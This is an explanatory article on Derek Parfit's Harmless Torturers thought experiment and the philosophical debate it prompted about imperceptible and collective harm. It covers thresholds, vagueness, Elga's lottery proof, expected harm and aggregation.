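# Parfit's Harmless Torturers and the Problem of Imperceptible Harm

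## The two torture cases and the argument they belong to

The Harmless Torturers is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about suffering that many people cause together, although no victim could notice the effect of any one of them. Derek Parfit introduced it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where it follows a companion case, the Bad Old Days. Philosophers use it to think about pollution, overfishing and other situations in which each person can say, with some plausibility, that his own choice changes nothing.

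Both cases have a thousand torturers, a thousand victims and an instrument for each victim. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns the switch on his own victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any one turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. In the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

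The table below shows the number of turns in each case, with the Bad Old Days before the slash and the Harmless Torturers after it.

| | Victim 1 | Victim 2 | … | Victim 1,000 | All victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturer 1 | 1,000 / 1 | 0 / 1 | … | 0 / 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Torturer 2 | 0 / 1 | 1,000 / 1 | … | 0 / 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Torturer 1,000 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | … | 1,000 / 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
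| All torturers | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | … | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 |

Both cases contain a million turns of the switch, a thousand by each torturer and a thousand on each victim. The cases differ only in how the turns are distributed. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer inflicts all thousand of his turns on his own victim, while each of the Harmless Torturers inflicts one turn on each of the thousand victims.

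In Parfit's Bad Old Days, as in the second case, no single turn of a switch is noticeable. A victim notices only the combined effect of his torturer's thousand turns. Readers commonly miss this. Julian Sanchez, for instance, retells the first case as one in which each torturer inflicts extreme agony on his victim by turning a switch, which would make the contrast one between a single terrible act and a thousand trifling ones. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, describes the case correctly and adds that the turns come ten seconds apart, so a torturer needs just under three hours to finish.

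This detail matters because someone who thinks that an unnoticeable effect never makes an act wrong cannot condemn the torturers in the Bad Old Days and excuse only the Harmless Torturers. On that view, no single turn of a switch is wrong in either case. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the old torturers never acted wrongly. The natural repair is to judge each old torturer's thousand turns together, since together they take his victim from mild pain to severe pain. But this repair does not show that the Harmless Torturers act wrongly, because each of them turns the switch only once on each victim.

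### The claim that one person makes no difference

Parfit's torture cases are part of a broader argument. The chapter before the one containing them deals with situations in which each person does better by making a certain choice, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all of them make it. In one example, most people drive to work, and a person who takes his car instead of the bus saves himself time but slows everyone else down. He might delay a hundred people by twenty seconds each, or a thousand people by two seconds each. Either way, the delays total more than half an hour, but most people would regard the effect on any one person as too trivial to count.

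Parfit hoped that moral motives, above all a sufficient concern for others, could get people out of such traps. A familiar objection is that when very many people are involved, what any one of them does makes no difference, so even a rational altruist has no reason to do his part. Parfit saw that this objection, if sound, would also undermine other motives. Someone who dislikes free-riding dislikes profiting at other people's expense, but he does not do that by withholding a contribution that would have helped nobody. Someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" can happily will that nobody contribute when he knows that his contribution would be useless.

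The objection looks especially bad for act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative would have had better consequences. Kagan (2011) notes in *Do I Make a Difference?* that critics usually attack consequentialism with cases in which someone harms one person to bring about a greater good. Consequentialists can accept those cases, since following their theory at least produces the best results. In Kagan's example, thousands of factories with tall smokestacks scatter their toxins so widely that nobody breathes in more than a single molecule from any one plant, and many people fall ill from all the molecules together. The only reason to object to what the factory owners do is its bad results, and consequentialism is supposed to judge acts by their results. But if one molecule more or less affects nobody's health, each owner can say that the results would have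 been no better had he stopped, and the consequentialist seems to have no ground for condemning him.

Other moral theories also have trouble with this problem. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky argues that appeals to fairness, or to taking part in a group project, face the same difficulty if the individual act does nothing towards the outcome.

### What counts as harming someone

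To answer the objection, Parfit needed a way to measure the effect of one person's act. His test, which he labelled (C6), compares the sum of all the benefits and losses that people would later receive if the agent acts with the sum if he does something else. An act harms someone if it results in that person suffering more harm than he otherwise would have, even if other people's acts are also among the causes.

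Parfit's test departs from the ordinary use of "benefit". Suppose I can save either J's life or K's arm, and I know that someone else will save J if I do not, while nobody else can save K's arm. Most people would say that I give a greater benefit by saving J. By Parfit's test, I give J no benefit, because he would have lived anyway, so I should save K's arm. That seems the right advice, even if one objects to using "benefit" this way.

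The rival method is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Parfit called this the share-of-the-total view and used a rescue case to argue against it. Rising floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform are just heavy enough to raise the lift that will save them. Five potential rescuers are at hand, but one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on his own. If he stays, the five together save a hundred, so his share is twenty lives. Because twenty is more than ten, the share-of-the-total view implies that he should stay. The ten people would then die needlessly, since the other four could have raised the lift without him. On the comparative test he should go, because, as Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics*, 110 people will then live rather than 100.

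One could try to patch the method by subtracting whatever a person takes away from the others' shares. When the fifth rescuer joins, the share of each of the other four falls from twenty-five lives to twenty. Subtracting those four losses of five from his own twenty leaves zero, which is correct, because he has contributed nothing. But the patch fails in Parfit's second rescue, where all four available people must take part or a hundred will die, and one of the four could save fifty elsewhere. His share is only twenty-five, so even on the patched view he should leave, with a net loss of fifty lives. To get this case right, one must also add whatever he contributes to the others' shares. His joining raises each of their three shares from zero to twenty-five, so he is credited with those seventy-five lives plus his own twenty-five, or a hundred in all. So is each of the other three. The method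 no longer divides the total among the rescuers and has become (C6).

Parfit rejected the view that each person is responsible for an equal share of the harm a group causes, which makes it harder to explain why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly. On that view, a thousand torturers who together cause a thousand agonies are each responsible for exactly one. Without it, Parfit had to ask how much worse off the victims are because a particular torturer pressed his button, and it seems that none of the victims could tell the difference.

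### The five mistakes

Parfit's chapter bears the title "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", and the share-of-the-total view is the first of them. The full list runs:

1. Crediting each member of a group with an equal share of what the group brings about.
2. Looking only at the effects of single acts and ignoring the effects of sets of acts.
3. Ignoring very small chances when they could affect very many people, or when people take them very many times.
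4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. Ignoring imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

Two of these mistakes matter most in the torture cases. The Second Mistake is to assume that, if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, the only effects that matter are those of that particular act. In Parfit's simplest counterexample, two people shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes any difference given what the other does, but it would be absurd to acquit them both. Parfit therefore says that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

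The Fifth Mistake is the belief that an act's effects on other people can never make it wrong if those people could not possibly notice them. The counterpart for benefits is that an act's good effects cannot make it what someone ought to do if nobody could notice them. Parfit meant acts whose effects on how people fare are too small for anyone to notice. He did not mean acts with noticeable effects but hidden causes, such as an unnoticed dose of radiation that gives someone cancer many years later.

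He also conceded that this mistake is easier to make than the one about small chances, because it is quite plausible to say that a benefit nobody can perceive is no benefit, whereas nobody can plausibly say that a tiny chance is no chance.

### Drops of water

Parfit's first case against the Fifth Mistake is about thirst. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, and a thousand altruists have a pint of water each. The altruists can pour their pints into a water-cart, which someone will drive to the men, who will share the water equally. Each pint therefore gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit stipulated that the water will relieve the pain of the men's thirst but do nothing for their health. This makes his argument harder to defend, because one might expect a person to notice any relief from pain that he gets.

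A man with no water might notice his first thousandth of a pint. So Parfit supposed that a hundred altruists have already poured, which guarantees each man a tenth of a pint, and that nobody can then feel the difference one more thousandth makes. (If a thousandth is still noticeable, one can increase the numbers, as in Nefsky's version with ten thousand men and ten thousand pints.) Clearly the remaining nine hundred should pour too. If they all do, each man drinks a whole pint instead of a tenth and is in much less pain. But someone who makes the Fifth Mistake cannot explain why any of the nine hundred ought to add his water, because each can truthfully say that nobody would notice.

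It doesn't help to say that each altruist in effect gives one man a full pint, because no man would have gone without a pint if this altruist had stayed at home. Nor can we credit the altruist with a share equal to one man's relief, since the rescue cases have already shown that counting shares this way leads to mistaken conclusions.

The case comes before the torture cases and already makes the Fifth Mistake look false, but it doesn't settle why the altruists should pour. Anyone who still insists that thirst cannot ease without the thirsty man noticing has to find the reason for pouring in what the altruists do together.

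Parfit presented the Drops of Water as a variant of a case that Jonathan Glover published in 1975 in a paper on the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who descend on a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl and empties it. A week later the bandits want to do it again but have developed scruples. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can detect the pleasure of eating a single bean, so one bandit suggests that each of them take one bean from every bowl. They leave with all the beans, pleased because they believe they have harmed no one.

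This is the torturers' grid with a hundred rows and columns instead of a thousand. Parfit wrote in an endnote that his chapter "derives entirely from the stimulus of this brilliant example". Glover's own answer was a principle of divisibility, which holds that when it takes a hundred acts to make a detectable difference, each act has caused a hundredth of the harm. He distinguished these cases from elections, where a vote that does not change the result has no effect on who wins. Running a heater during a power shortage does have an effect, even if it only prolongs everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second.

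### One victim or a thousand

Unlike the water-cart case, Parfit's torturers case includes an earlier period in which the same people made the same number of turns in a way that everyone agrees was wrong. We can therefore ask whether spreading the turns across many victims makes their conduct any better. Parfit answered that each Harmless Torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days. Edmonds quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who calls this solution "not uncontentious" and asks whether a man who brings one victim to excruciating pain really does nothing worse than a man who moves each of a thousand victims one undetectable step towards it.

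Much of the later literature drops this comparison because it considers only a single victim. Kagan wires one person to a machine with a thousand switches and gives a thousand people one switch each. When 778 people have flipped their switches, the victim is in considerable pain, but he could not tell this pain from what he felt at 777. Nefsky has a thousand people each turn a dial up by one notch. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, has them raise their hands, and the number of raised hands sets the power of a "discomfort machine". Kagan and Nefsky both say that they adapted Parfit's example.

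The one-victim version is simpler, and it isolates the question of whether a single step can make someone worse off. But it also changes the problem, because it keeps only one of the table's thousand columns. There are a thousand turns instead of a million, and each person contributes a thousandth of one agony. Each Harmless Torturer contributes a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand victims, which is equivalent to one whole agony if such amounts exist and add up. Parfit's claim that each torturer acts as badly as before has no counterpart when there is only one victim. Someone could also grant that a participant in the one-victim version does a little harm, but still think that the wrong is minor or that a modest benefit to the participant might outweigh it. Elga rules out the second possibility by stipulating that only the victim's well-being is at stake, so even the smallest harm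 would be enough to count against raising one's hand. An argument about the single victim may therefore show that a participant does wrong without showing how serious the wrong is.

Parfit considered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly in his own version of the case, which has a thousand victims. The individual explanation is that each torturer's own act causes great suffering in total, though only slight suffering for each victim. The group explanation is that each torturer belongs to a group who together cause great suffering, even if his own press of the button makes nobody's pain worse.

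## Whether pain can get worse without the victim noticing

The individual explanation works only if pressing the button makes each victim's pain a little worse, even though he cannot tell. Many people find that idea incoherent. Pain, they think, is a matter of how things feel, so if two states feel alike to the person in them, neither can be the more painful. Parfit argued that this natural view leads to an absurd result once we combine it with another assumption that looks just as safe. The two assumptions are:

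- (A) Someone's pain cannot become better or worse by an amount that he could not possibly notice.
- (B) "At least as bad as", applied to pains, is transitive. If pain Z is at least as bad as pain Y, and Y is at least as bad as X, then Z is at least as bad as X.

He applied the argument to the water-cart case. In Outcome 100, only the first hundred altruists pour, and each wounded man drinks a tenth of a pint. In Outcome 101, one more altruist joins them. No man can notice the extra thousandth of a pint, so by (A) his thirst has not become less painful, and his pain is at least as bad as in Outcome 100. By the same reasoning, his pain in Outcome 102 is at least as bad as in Outcome 101, so by (B) it is also at least as bad as in Outcome 100. After nine hundred such steps we reach Outcome 1,000, in which every man drinks a whole pint, and his pain must be at least as bad as it was on a tenth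 of a pint. This implies that drinking the other nine-tenths does nothing to relieve a man's agonising thirst, which is absurd, so we must reject either (A) or (B).

The argument also applies to the torture cases. A victim doesn't notice any single turn of the switch, so by (A) his pain before each turn is at least as bad as his pain after it. By (B), the mild pain he starts the day with is then at least as bad as the severe pain he ends it with.

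### Parfit's case against (A)

Parfit gave up (A). In his view, a pain is worse in the morally relevant sense if the person minds it more, or wants more strongly for it to stop. Someone can mind a pain slightly more without being able to detect the change. People make small mistakes when they report other features of their experience, and Parfit saw no reason to think they are infallible about how much they mind a pain.

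Chappell defended a similar view in the discussion under his blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). Suppose someone is so bad at introspection, or at remembering how he felt a moment ago, that even a fairly large increase in pain does not change what he reports, though he is still in more pain. If a person with a terrible memory can miss a large increase, a person with a normal memory can presumably miss a minute one.

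Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objected to the way Parfit saved (B) by rejecting (A). She argued that we need a "fix" on the things a relation relates to know that it is transitive, because otherwise we cannot tell whether people are applying it consistently. If people can be wrong about their own pain, they can misapply "at least as bad as", and then it is unclear what Parfit was calling transitive.

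As an objection to transitivity itself, this seems to prove too much, since people also misjudge lengths by eye and "at least as long as" is still transitive. But we can check a length with a ruler, whereas the best evidence about a pain is usually what the sufferer tells us. Parfit has to say that this evidence fails for exactly the small differences his argument depends on. This commits him to facts about pain that perhaps nobody could ever check, which is uncomfortable but not contradictory.

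Shrader-Frechette preferred to keep (A) and count an increase in risk as a harm. A turn of the switch that causes no felt pain may still move the victim closer to the point where he will feel some. She compared this to how engineers estimate the danger of radiation, at about 0.0002 cancers for each rad (a unit of dose). However, her version of (A) is not quite Parfit's, which is about what the victim himself could notice. She took "imperceptible" to mean unmeasurable, so a change in the victim's cells counts as perceptible if a fine enough instrument could detect it. Her proposal also requires that the victim eventually feels some turn of the switch, but Parfit stipulated that he never does.

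### Keeping (A) and giving up (B)

Someone who cannot make sense of unnoticed pain can still avoid the absurd conclusion by denying (B). They would then say that no turn of the switch makes the victim's pain any worse, but that the pain after a thousand turns is far worse than at the start. In *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms*, Regan (2000) gave the name "ex nihilo" to the general claim that a series of changes can end in something worse even though none of them altered the value of the situation.

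Parfit pointed out that this position does not excuse the torturers. Anyone who holds it has to admit that when acts together make someone's pain much worse, they can be wrong because of their effects on that pain, even though none of them makes it worse. So the Fifth Mistake is a mistake whichever premise one rejects.

The choice affects how we can explain what the Harmless Torturers do wrong. If (A) is false, the individual explanation may be right. If (A) is true and (B) is false, none of the torturers makes anyone suffer more, and only the group explanation remains.

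### Kagan's argument that the case is impossible

Kagan shared the intuition behind (A), at least where pain is concerned. Pain is bad because of how it feels, and he doubted that it made sense to speak of pain increasing imperceptibly. An extra switch sends more current through the victim and may make his neurons fire faster, but Kagan saw no moral importance in that alone. He denied that the case could exist, arguing that if every step feels exactly like the one before, the steps cannot lead from no pain to agony.

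Suppose we ask the victim whether he is in pain. With no switches flipped (state 0), he answers "no". If state 1 feels no different from state 0, he must give the same answer, because a different answer would show that he perceived a difference. The same goes for state 2, and so on up to state 1,000, where he would still answer "no" despite being in agony. But in state 1,000 he obviously answers "yes", so his answer must change somewhere, and Kagan concluded that the victim feels a difference at that step.

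Adding more switches doesn't help, because the victim's answer still has to change somewhere in the longer series. Kagan's victim, unlike Parfit's, starts with no pain, but the argument doesn't depend on this. For any two states that the victim can tell apart, we can ask him whether he is in the first state rather than the last, and apply the same reasoning to the states in between.

Kagan imagined the victim moving gradually from a confident "no" to a flat "yes", perhaps first becoming less sure and then starting to mention some very mild discomfort. Two neighbouring states could differ only in how often he reports discomfort, such as ten times in a hundred in one and eleven in the next. Kagan also treated the states as alternatives at a single moment, since pain may feel worse simply because it has gone on longer.

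An obvious reply is that a victim who compared two neighbouring states would notice no difference. Kagan accepted that this might be true. But even if states 66 and 67 seem the same when compared directly, state 66 might feel just like state 0 while state 67 does not. The victim would then discover the difference only by comparing each with state 0. Kagan called such a difference perceivable, but he was content to let others say simply that the victim feels different in the two states.

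This concession brings Kagan close to Parfit. If comparing a state with state 0 counts as noticing, (A) can be true, but the victim could notice at least one of the steps. If it does not count, his pain has become worse without his noticing, and (A) is false. Either way, he is worse off in state 67 than in state 66. However, Kagan's argument shows at most that the series contains a threshold, not that every step makes the pain slightly worse. Even if there are many thresholds, as Kagan expected, some steps may make no difference to how the victim feels.

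### Nefsky's reply and the paradox of the heap

Nefsky answered Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). One of her objections, as Gunnemyr explains in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), is that the victim's reports are too crude, because his pain rises in tiny increments and he can describe it only with "yes" or "no". If he has to choose between them, he must switch answers at some point, but how he feels need not change at that point.

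Nefsky also described a machine that registers voltage only in whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Once the voltage is close enough to a kilovolt, the machine could register a kilovolt at any moment. When it does so probably depends on mechanical or environmental factors, so we cannot say that it would have stayed at zero without the latest nanovolt.

Chappell replied that we should hold those other factors fixed. Given the conditions at that moment, there must be some lowest voltage at which the machine would have registered a kilovolt, so some increment made the difference, even if it was an earlier one. That seems right about the machine. If the stray factors affect the victim's pain, then some increment in the current also makes him hurt more. But if they affect only his answers, an increment may change what he says without changing his pain.

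For the other objection, Nefsky first removes the reports from Kagan's argument. This leaves the claims that the victim is in no pain at state 0 and that, if he is in no pain at one state, he is in no pain at the next. Together they imply that he is in no pain at state 1,000. This argument has the form of the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox, which Parfit had already linked to (A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the paradox to words with blurred boundaries. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it appears that no number of grains is a heap. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong. Nefsky objects that Kagan treats the same kind of puzzle as a straightforward proof that one of its premises is false.

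Kagan had tried to distinguish the two arguments in a footnote. The paradox of the heap requires only that one more grain cannot turn a non-heap into a heap, which can be true even if the grain makes a perceptible difference. Chappell drew a similar distinction between vague words and the facts they describe. There may be no exact point at which a pain becomes severe, but pain comes in degrees, and he thought that what mattered morally was how much it hurt. This is a better defence of Parfit than of Kagan, since it allows each step to hurt slightly more even if the victim could never report the increase.

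### What theories of vagueness can settle

Gunnemyr tried to settle the dispute by applying three leading theories of vagueness to the victim. He found that all three give us reason to reject the premise that a victim who is in no pain in one state is always in no pain in the next.

On the epistemic view, vague expressions have exact boundaries that we do not know, so one particular switch takes the victim from not being in pain to being in pain. Three-valued logic allows the sentence "the victim is in pain" to be indefinite as well as true or false. The series then has two sharp boundaries, one where the sentence stops being false and another where it becomes true. Supervaluationism counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. On one of these, pain might start at the 100th switch, and on another at the 120th. Pain starts somewhere on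 all of them, so it is true that there is a first state in which the victim is in pain, although no particular state is first on all of them.

Gunnemyr argued that the boundaries these theories imply do not vindicate Kagan, because they are boundaries in the use of the expression "in pain". On Timothy Williamson's version of the epistemic view, for example, their location depends on how people use the words. Ordinary usage might put the boundary between states 119 and 120 even if the victim feels the same in both. If only felt differences matter morally, as Kagan assumed, crossing that boundary does the victim no harm.

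Gunnemyr also considered versions of Kagan's argument that deal directly with perception. One assumes that a victim who cannot tell any state from the next cannot tell the first state from the last. Most philosophers reject that assumption. In a long row of paint samples, each may look the same as the next even though the first is plainly red and the last plainly orange.

Another version compares each state with state 0. The victim cannot tell state 1 from state 0 but can easily tell state 1,000 from it, so there should be a first state that he can tell from state 0. Gunnemyr replied that there may be no such sharp boundary. It may be indeterminate whether state 67 feels different from state 0, indeterminate whether that is indeterminate, and so on.

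However, the victim's behaviour is not indeterminate in the same way. If we give him buttons marked "yes", "no" and "indeterminate", there will be a first state at which he presses something other than "no". Anyone who denies that his feelings have changed at that state has to distrust his responses, which brings the dispute back to Nefsky's doubts about reports.

### Elga's proof

Elga looked for an argument that does not depend on any of these disputed claims about reports, vagueness or the transitivity of pain. His target is a short defence of someone in the one-victim version who raises his hand and so moves the machine up one level. The defence combines two claims:

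- No Threshold: no level of the machine is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
- Permissible: suppose someone must either do a certain thing or not do it, and only one person's well-being is at stake. If that person would be no worse off as a result, however things stand outside the agent's control, then doing it is permissible.

If No Threshold is true, a person who raises a hand leaves the victim no worse off, however many others do the same. Permissible then implies that raising a hand is all right.

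The problem with this is easiest to see with a machine that has only four levels, from no pain at level 0 to terrible pain at level 3. Suppose we have to subject the victim to one of two lotteries, and the same fair ticket draw decides the result whichever lottery we choose.

| Ticket drawn | Level in the milder lottery | Level in the harsher lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

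Whichever ticket comes up, the harsher lottery puts the victim one level of pain higher than the milder lottery would. If No Threshold is true, he is no worse off on any ticket, so Permissible implies that we may choose the harsher lottery. But both lotteries give him a one-in-three chance of level 1 and a one-in-three chance of level 2. The remaining one-in-three chance is of no pain in the milder lottery and of the worst pain in the harsher one. The harsher lottery is clearly worse for him, and we may not choose it. No Threshold and Permissible therefore cannot both be true.

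Elga's proof does this with a thousand tickets. Let Zi be the prospect of level i, and let L[…] be a fair lottery over the prospects listed in the brackets, one for each ticket in order. He needs three premises:

- Harm: if it is permissible to subject a victim to X rather than Y, then X is not worse for him than Y.
- Worsen: if A′ is much worse than A, then L[B1, …, Bn, A′] is worse than L[A, B1, …, Bn].
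- Endpoints: Z1000 is much worse than Z0.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Assume Permissible. If no ticket in one lottery has a worse result than the same ticket in another, it is permissible to choose the first lottery over the second.
2. By Harm, the first lottery is then not worse for the victim than the second.
3. By Worsen and Endpoints, L[Z1, …, Z1000] is worse than L[Z0, …, Z999].
4. So at least one ticket must have a worse result in L[Z1, …, Z1000] than in L[Z0, …, Z999]. But the two results on any ticket are always neighbouring levels, so No Threshold is false.

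Worsen is the premise that most needs scrutiny. The prospects B1 to Bn keep their chances but move to different tickets, and under Worsen, the move is irrelevant. Elga supported Worsen with the example of a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. Nobody would swap it for a ticket with the same chance of a year of extreme discomfort, even if the two tickets were decided by separate draws. Adding the same further prizes to both tickets, with the same chances, would not make the swap more reasonable.

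Elga argued that this remains so even if "not worse than" is not transitive for the further prizes. Prize 1 might be worse than prize 3, for example, although it is no worse than prize 2 and prize 2 is no worse than prize 3. Someone who has given up (B) therefore cannot dismiss the proof as another appeal to transitivity. He could reject Worsen and compare the lotteries ticket by ticket, but he would then have to say that the victim loses nothing when we replace a chance of no pain with an equal chance of agony.

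Elga's proof adapts an argument that Zach Barnett published in 2018 against the claim that a single drop of water cannot affect how much a thirsty person suffers. Barnett's argument uses different people with different outcomes, while Elga's uses different tickets. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, showed how to strengthen Barnett's argument. Critics can dispute the principles about group well-being that arguments of this kind rely on, a problem Elga avoided by considering only one victim.

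The proof shows that No Threshold and Permissible cannot both be true, but not which of them is false. This defeats the defence of raising one's hand, which needs both. Someone who accepts (A) can still say that no level is worse than the one below it if he gives up Permissible. He then has to allow that an act can be wrong even if it is certain to leave the only person at stake no worse off, much as Parfit said he would. An act consequentialist cannot give up Permissible, because her view implies it, so she has to give up No Threshold.

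Elga did not try to say where a threshold lies or how many there are. Every level might be slightly worse than the last, as Parfit believed, or only some might be. On some views of vagueness, it is true that at least one step is harmful, but no statement that a particular step is harmful is true. The proof also doesn't show that raising one's hand is wrong. A participant could accept it and still argue that his own chance of making a difference is too small to matter, a defence that Elga set aside.

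## Whether tiny harms to a thousand people add up to one great harm

Even if at least some turns of the switch make a victim's pain worse, the individual explanation still has to show that a torturer who presses his button once does great harm. Parfit claimed that each Harmless Torturer acts "just as wrongly" as he did in the Bad Old Days, because he inflicts as much total suffering across a thousand victims as he used to inflict on one.

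The claim that one torturer's tiny harms to a thousand victims add up to a great harm relies on aggregation, which means adding up harms or benefits to different people in order to weigh the total against something else. This is easy to confuse with adding up what a thousand torturers do to the same person. Nobody doubts that a thousand turns on one instrument add up to agony, because the victim feels the result. When one torturer harms a thousand victims slightly, no victim feels the total.

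In a talk near the end of his life, Parfit defended a principle about outcomes that is hard to dispute. If people bear the same burdens in two situations, the situations are equally bad, whether one person imposed each burden or many people imposed it together. The Harmless Torturers' victims therefore have just as bad a day as victims did in the Bad Old Days. But the principle doesn't settle how much of that badness we can attribute to any one torturer.

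### The average turn and the last turn

Let h(i) be the badness of a victim's pain after i turns of the switch. The first turn adds h(1) − h(0), the next adds h(2) − h(1), and so on. When we add up all thousand increases, everything in the middle cancels:

[h(1) − h(0)] + [h(2) − h(1)] + … + [h(1000) − h(999)] = h(1000) − h(0)

The right-hand side is the severe pain at the end minus the mild pain at the start. If we call this amount one agony, the average turn adds a thousandth of an agony, however unevenly the pain rises. A torturer turns the switch once for each of a thousand victims, and a thousand average turns add up to one agony. Chappell makes this calculation and concludes that we can expect each press of the button to cause as much pain as fully torturing one person.

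However, Parfit's own test for harm, (C6), asks what would have happened if this torturer had not pressed his button. If the other 999 are going to press theirs anyway, his press takes each victim from 999 turns to 1,000, so he adds only h(1000) − h(999). It doesn't matter who presses first, since the same is true of every torturer. How much he adds then depends on how the pain rises:

| How the pain rises | Last turn, for one victim | Last turn, for all 1,000 victims |
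|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each time | 0.001 agonies | 1 agony |
| Ever faster (as the square of the number of turns) | about 0.002 agonies | about 2 agonies |
| Ever more slowly (as the square root) | about 0.0005 agonies | about half an agony |
| In 40 equal jumps, at every 25th turn | 0.025 agonies | 25 agonies |
| In 33 equal jumps, at every 30th turn | 0 | 0 |

If the jumps come at every 25th turn, each of the thousand torturers does twenty-five agonies' worth of harm, although the victims suffer only a thousand agonies between them. If the jumps come at every 30th turn, the last one comes at turn 990 and no torturer does any harm. These results look strange, but anyone who rejects the share-of-the-total view has already accepted that individual contributions need not add up to what the group does. The results do undermine the claim that each torturer imposes an *equally* great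 total. That claim is true only if the last turn does an average amount of harm, which the description of the case does not guarantee.

Having a thousand victims helps Parfit here, because the jumps in pain will probably come at different points for different victims. If each victim's pain jumps at every 25th turn, but the victims are out of step with one another, the last turn will produce a jump for about forty of them. Each of the forty suffers an extra fortieth of an agony, so the total is again one agony. With only one victim, the jumps can't average out in this way. But even with a thousand victims, a torturer adds less than one agony if everybody's pain levels off towards the end.

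### Kagan's chickens

A torturer who doesn't know how much harm his own button press will add can still consider its expected harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit reasoned in the same way about voting. He took the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election to be about one in a hundred million, in a country that then had two hundred million people. On those figures, voting for the better candidate is worthwhile if the average American would gain from that candidate's victory more than half of what the voter gives up by voting.

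Kagan applied this reasoning to someone buying a chicken. He assumed that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the buyer's pleasure in eating it. In his example, the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after selling 25. A customer who has no idea how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected harm of buying a chicken is therefore the suffering of one chicken, even though a purchase will probably change nothing. The size of the crate doesn't affect the expected harm, because doubling it halves the chance of triggering an order but doubles the number of chickens ordered.

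Kagan pointed out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether they were the 25th to buy. If exactly 25 people buy chickens, any one of them could have prevented the order by walking past. If 67 people do, the butcher orders two more crates whether or not any particular person buys. Even the customer who bought the fiftieth chicken made no difference to the order, because the next customer would have bought the fiftieth instead.

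Kagan then imagined a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove to him that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. His purchase would bring the total to 67, so he knows it will harm no chickens. Kagan conceded that in this case a consequentialist has no objection to his buying one, apart from the example he might set.

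The same reasoning applies to a torturer who thinks that any number of his colleagues, from 0 to 999, is equally likely to turn up. His press is then equally likely to be any of the thousand turns, so his expected harm to each victim is that of the average turn, a thousandth of the full agony. Across a thousand victims, this adds up to one full agony. In Parfit's case, however, the torturers know that everybody will press, which seems to put them in the position of the customer who got the phone call.

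But that customer learned both the day's total and the number that triggers an order. A torturer may know that he will make the thousandth turn without knowing where any of the thresholds lie. Unless he has reason to think that the last turn adds less harm than most, he should still expect it to do average harm. Kagan's argument can therefore still show that a torturer acts wrongly when he knows exactly what his colleagues will do, as long as he doesn't know too much about his victims' thresholds.

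### Budolfson's objection

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know too much for this kind of argument to work. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest to burn in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

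The 18,001st sale is a threshold, because it would lead to 5,000 more T-shirts. The expected effect of buying one T-shirt would be one more T-shirt only if the purchase had a one in 5,000 chance of being that exact sale. Richard's sales history shows that the chance is far smaller.

Budolfson thinks the meat trade works in much the same way. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat left over, which they sell for dog food or animal feed, and cattle ranchers decide how many animals to raise mainly based on their land and budget. Even a small amount of slack, if it is reliably there, will almost certainly absorb the effect of a single purchase. He adds that, on the consequentialist view, factory farmers could make it harmless to buy their meat by breeding and wasting even more animals.

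The torture machines have no such slack between the button and the current, and the victims' pain does rise from mild to severe over the thousand turns. The objection therefore applies only if the torturers have reason to believe that the pain levels off before the last turn. Suppose they know that it cannot get any worse after 900 turns. Then each torturer's own press adds nothing, and its expected harm is zero. Like Budolfson's farmers, the torturers could bring this about on purpose, in their case by recruiting more torturers. Surely that would not make them innocent, so expected harm cannot fully explain what they do wrong.

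### Whether any victim has a serious complaint

Even if a torturer's press does cause a whole agony in total, some philosophers would deny that he acts as badly as someone who tortures one person. They think we should weigh the harm to each person separately. Since nobody suffers the total, each victim can complain only that the torturer made his own pain worse by about a thousandth of an agony.

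John Taurek took an extreme version of this view in a 1977 paper, refusing to take seriously the idea of a sum of two people's losses. He observed that a crowd of people with minor headaches does not add up to anyone having a migraine. Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that the headaches might together be as bad as a migraine, even though nobody has one. A person who expects fifty headaches over his lifetime can sensibly judge them worse than one migraine, and Parfit thought that "sum of suffering" means the same thing when the fifty headaches are spread across fifty people.

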